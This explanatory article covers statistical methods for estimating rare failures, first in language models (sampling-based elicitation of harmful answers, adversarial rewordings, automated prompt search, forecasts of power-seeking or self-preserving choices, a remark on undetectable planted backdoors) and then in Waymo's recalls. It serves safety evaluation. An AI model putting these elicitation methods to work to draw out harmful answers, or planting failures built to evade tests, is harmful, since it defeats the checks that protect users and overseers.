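Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one when it is run again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

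Some of this increase may come from the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 safe answers. The researchers acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and these mistakes affect their estimates.

The study estimated the probability of a harmful answer using importance sampling, which here meant drawing answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would usually contain no harmful ones. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a model that is available only through a website.

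The researchers also had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Taking 10,000 plain samples is too few to check the estimate for the original wording, but a probability of 28% is easy to check, and plain sampling of the worst rewordings quickly produced harmful answers.

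### Coverage and varied search

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer, which is a problem for coverage measures. A tester might build a grid of 20 topics, such as fraud or medical advice, and 15 tactics, such as flattery or false urgency, which gives 300 cells. But a request and its rewordings usually belong in the same cell, and a safe answer to one is weak evidence that the others would get safe answers too. Even repeating the same prompt may give a different result. Grid coverage can show that nobody has tested medical advice, but it is likely to be a poor guide to how many failures remain.

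Testers can also measure coverage by internal activations, as in *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models*. They then don't have to choose topics, but as with image networks, they can still miss failures that depend on a combination of units. A long, ordinary document will also probably activate more units than a short, dangerous request, so a tester could raise coverage just by using longer texts.

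In an automated search for bad responses, one language model typically writes prompts, the tested model answers them and a judge scores the answers. Like searches in driving simulators, this search tends to find the same failure repeatedly, often by rephrasing a prompt that already worked. Testers therefore reward variety or use quality-diversity search, which looks for successful prompts in each cell of a grid of topics and tactics. The search will also find answers that the judge wrongly rates as harmful, so people should check examples from every cell, including cells with few results.

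### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer may test 1,000 prompts before release and then receive a million a day. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the model gives one such answer a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days. But the risk varies greatly between prompts, and much of it often comes from the riskiest few. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt will be in a sample much larger than the one they tested.

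They start by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability p, the probability that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of very large or small values, describes a few forms that the upper end of a distribution can take. Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel form, in which

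log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for high scores, with a below zero. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and the corresponding probability is p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). A tenfold increase in n always multiplies −log p by the same factor.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is 2/3:

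| Number of prompts | Exponent | Probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the exponent at 1,000 prompts were −4.5 instead of −4, the forecast for 100,000 would be about one in 340.

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that Claude models from 2024 would give one specific harmful answer to each prompt, then used small sets of prompts to forecast the highest probability in larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes.

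The other forecasts could be very wrong. The average error across all sample sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the errors were at most one power of ten, the rest must have averaged at least 3.5, which is a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had a larger average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

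The researchers also forecast whether any of up to 90,000 system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. In the cases that matter most, where no tested prompt had raised the probability of such an answer above 50%, their forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

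All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. If users invent a new kind of request after release, the ten highest scores contain no information about it. Angell and colleagues applied a related calculation to their reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst case in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both.

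### Estimating outputs that no sample contains

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the case in which the model is deterministic and only the input is random. The aim of low-probability estimation is to find

P = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

where D is a precisely defined distribution of inputs, M(x) is the model's output, and C is 1 if the output has the unwanted property and 0 otherwise.

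The experiments used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of random text. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token next. About 4.3 billion runs for each model and kind of text established the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need to find such an input. It records the model's final internal activations for n ordinary inputs and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It then combines every a with every b and calculates the share of the n² combinations that would produce the token.

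Suppose the token appears only when a and b are both unusual, and each is unusual in one input out of 10,000. If the two are independent, the true probability is one in 100 million, so 65,536 inputs will almost certainly not include an example. But they will include about 6.6 unusual values of a and 6.6 of b. Pairing every a with every b therefore gives about 43 combinations that produce the token out of 4.3 billion, or one in 100 million, which is correct. If the same inputs always made both parts unusual, however, the true probability would be one in 10,000, and the estimate would be 10,000 times too low.

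Importance sampling gave the best results in Wu and Hilton's tests. They note that it could fail when it is extremely hard to find an input that produces the output in question. For instance, if a model scrambled its input with a secure hash function, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output would still be easy to calculate.

Wu and Hilton also had to adjust each method's results before comparing them, because many estimates were zero and the scoring formula can't handle zeros. The adjustment used the known true probabilities, so a tester could not make it in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) developed a score that accepts zeros and compared the unadjusted estimates on the same small models. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic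 logit decomposition tended to overestimate.

They also introduced a method that applies splitting to the activations, moving in stages towards those that would produce the token. Its estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from token to token. Which method came out best depended on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton's formula for the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs only 1.4. Quadratic logit decomposition beat the new method under this formula because its errors were mostly on the high side. When errors in both directions cost about the same, the new method was better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly equal on the two-layer one.

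An agent's failure usually involves many tokens and tool calls. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to conversations with several turns but have not tested it. The importance weights multiply from turn to turn, as they do for drivers in simulated traffic, so a long task could need far more runs. The tester would also need a simulated user, and any difference between that user and real ones would affect the estimate.

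## Why do failures still appear after extensive testing?

Waymo tests its driverless taxis extensively. When it announced its World Model in February, it said its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds. Yet between December 2025 and November 2026, the company issued at least five safety recalls of its driving systems. Waymo owns the cars, so in practice a recall means it updates the software or restricts where they drive.

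US manufacturers must describe each safety defect to NHTSA, so recall filings are a useful public record of how a heavily tested system fails. However, Waymo's filings on construction zones, flooding and school buses do not describe what it had simulated beforehand, so they can't show whether its simulations missed these failures or never included the situations that caused them.

### Thirteen entries into construction zones

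On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Waymo cars made five more such entries on 19 April. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs, even though the closures were planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

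On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 of its driving systems capable of driverless freeway driving.

Waymo said its software put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

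A planner can have a wrong priority and still pass ordinary tests. Suppose it gives a penalty of 8 to stopping on a freeway and 5 to driving between cones, and always chooses the path with the lowest penalty. With cones beside a clear lane, it stays in the lane. With a stalled truck ahead and the next lane open, it changes lanes, as it should. But with a truck ahead and cones alongside, it drives between the cones because the penalty is lower than for stopping. A tester who tried the cones and the truck separately would see two passes. Testing every pair of conditions would include the combination, but the run would still pass if the test oracle counted only collisions as failures.

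If the cars failed to recognise the zone, the test plan may have described closures too coarsely. Waymo probably included construction zones as a variable, since they are an obvious driving condition to test, but it may have omitted values such as a ramp closed only by signs or an unusual spacing of cones. The filing has too little detail to determine whether the tests lacked such a value, missed a combination of values or had a poor oracle.

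Rarity alone is a weaker explanation, because the cars seem to have failed repeatedly once they met the wrong kind of closure, with six entries in nine days and seven on a single day. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place. The closures may still have been rare in Waymo's test data.

Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The company improved how its cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detect they may be in one. It also improved how it identifies planned closures and let remote staff give more help to a car that enters one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

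Waymo's cars again entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three entries came just after a software update on 6 November meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.

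California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department told KQED that incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective actions, and that the latest incidents happened after these were in place (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo also halted freeway driving elsewhere and recalled 4,488 vehicles, and was still working on a remedy in late November.

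It isn't clear whether the June update made these entries rarer. There were 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and its fleet was larger by autumn, so a fair comparison would need the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

### A flooded road and a stopped school bus

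On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) adds that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather.

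The car could detect floodwater, so Waymo's engineers had evidently considered it, and a missing variable is unlikely. The clearest fault is that the car didn't stop. A test oracle that only required it to slow down for water would have passed it. Waymo says the defect occurs on higher-speed roads, so the tests may also have lacked floodwater on those roads. Rarity is another possible explanation, since impassable water on a fast road is rare. The filing doesn't show which explanation is right.

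Waymo's first remedy was to use weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This shrank the operational design domain without correcting the cars' response to flooding, and it works only as well as Waymo can predict floods.

The school-bus failure began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 driving systems and lists 12 citations but no collisions.

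The stated cause is again a wrong priority. The older rule about priority vehicles and the new prediction method could each have passed its own tests, because the fault arose from how they worked together. It is unclear from the filing whether Waymo tested the new release on stopped school buses. The failure is unlikely to have been extremely rare, since the first known case was on 22 September and Waymo had deployed the release broadly only in mid-September.

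Waymo reported that it had validated a fix and installed it in all the affected cars by 17 November. But on 12 January 2026, another of its cars passed a stopped school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from federal accident investigators, describes a different cause. The car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

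A simulator in which remote assistants always give the right answer can't reveal this failure. The assistant's advice affects what the car does, so testers need to include people's mistakes when they test the complete service. The NTSB account does not describe how Waymo tests this.

In November, NHTSA began to examine whether the school-bus fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Later changes may therefore have helped, but citations are an incomplete count of incidents, since the first known case in 2025 did not lead to one.

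Another recall in November followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This failure depended on the order of events, so the car could have passed both a test with the officer visible throughout and one with the officer hidden throughout.

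### The long tail of rare failures

A developer may make slow progress even if every fix works, as Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). If a system's failures have a very large number of rare causes, testing reveals only a few of them, and fixing those few makes little difference.

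Suppose a car has 1,000 types of failure, and each occurs once in ten million miles on average. Together they cause one failure every 10,000 miles. The probability that a particular type appears in a million test miles is

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095,

so the tests reveal about 95 types. Fixing all of them leaves 905 and cuts the failure rate by only 9.5%, to one failure in about 11,000 miles.

Another car might also fail once every 10,000 miles, but with only ten types of failure, each occurring once in 100,000 miles. Testing helps this car much more:

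| Test miles | Cut in failure rate, 1,000 rare types | Cut in failure rate, 10 common types |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10 million | 63% | almost 100% |
| 50 million | 99.3% | almost 100% |

A developer can distinguish the two cars by counting repeated failures. Each would fail about 100 times in a million miles. For the first car, about 90 failures would be of types seen only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is that about 90% of future failures will be of new types if nothing is fixed. For the second car, almost every failure would be a repeat.

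Simulation can supply many more miles, but it reveals only the failures that the simulator can reproduce. If the simulator can reproduce 600 of the first car's 1,000 failure types, a billion simulated miles would almost certainly reveal all 600. Fixing them would cut the failure rate by 60%. Another billion miles in the same simulator would bring no further improvement.

The argument is weaker if one change can fix many types of failure. For example, training a detector on more varied road closures might prevent failures at closures that nobody has tested. The extent of this effect has to be measured, and the return of Waymo's closed-lane problem suggests that a broad fix can still leave failures of the same general kind.

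If secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a model can plant failures that no efficient test can find from the model's inputs and outputs alone. This theoretical result does not rule out finding accidental failures, because they are not designed to evade tests.

### How an update weakens earlier evidence

The long-tail calculation assumes that fixes never cause new failures, which is optimistic. Waymo says the behaviour in the school-bus case appeared only with the August 2025 release, so no amount of driving with earlier versions could have revealed it.

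Evidence from an old version still has some value if testers can limit how much the new one differs. Let p_old and p_new be the failure rates of the two versions, and let d be the rate at which the new version fails in situations that the old one would have handled. Then

p_new ≤ p_old + d.

Suppose the old version drove 100 million miles without a certain kind of failure. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is below three in 100 million miles. The testers then run both versions through the same one million simulated miles and find no case in which only the new version fails. By the same rule, the rate of such cases, d, is below three in a million miles. Adding the two limits gives a limit for the new version of about 3.03 in a million miles, roughly 100 times the old version's limit. Each of the two added limits holds with 95% confidence, so their sum holds with at least 90% confidence.

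Running more miles with both versions would tighten the limit, but only for situations that the simulator includes and reproduces well. A million miles with few stopped school buses would be poor evidence about the August release. Testers may also not know which situations to repeat after retraining a learned system.

Urgent fixes leave less time for these checks. Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo kept operating after quick fixes for flooding, school buses and construction zones, and that further incidents followed each time. He thinks temporary restrictions are hard to make work because a company can't track every hazard as it arises. He wrote this after the June recall, and the autumn entries into closed lanes strengthen his case.

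These examples can't show how often quick fixes fail, because a fix that works seldom attracts attention. Koopman also asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning has made Waymo's software harder to fix, but the filings contain too little information about the software's design to answer that.

### Missed failures and a low crash rate

A car can have failures that its developer missed and still crash less often than human drivers do. Waymo's latest comparison, published in September 2026, covers 271 million driverless miles. The company calculated that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). The difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

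Waymo calls this an 82% reduction, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury-causing crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Waymo also reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

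In July, IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, also found a large difference in crash rates. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Those rates amount to about 64 crashes for Waymo and 203 for human drivers over the same distance, a difference too large to be due to chance.

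The difference varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports Austin as the exception to the overall result. An average over several cities is therefore a poor guide to the crash rate in any one of them, and it can change when a company moves cars between cities, even if the software stays the same.

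Critics question the data and methods behind these comparisons. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Loupia calls Waymo's results promising but cautions that they depend on the method. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but the IIHS study makes it harder to dismiss the overall safety advantage as a product of Waymo's own analysis.

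Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane entries in October and November, so they would add nothing to its crash rate. But if each entry had a 1% chance of hitting a road worker, the chance of at least one such collision would be about 10%. The risk would fall mainly on people working in closed lanes, and a low average crash rate elsewhere would do little to protect them.

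Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but they don't all test the same system, because Waymo has repeatedly changed its software. It also expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025. Its earlier miles on city streets are weak evidence about how its current software handles a closed freeway lane.
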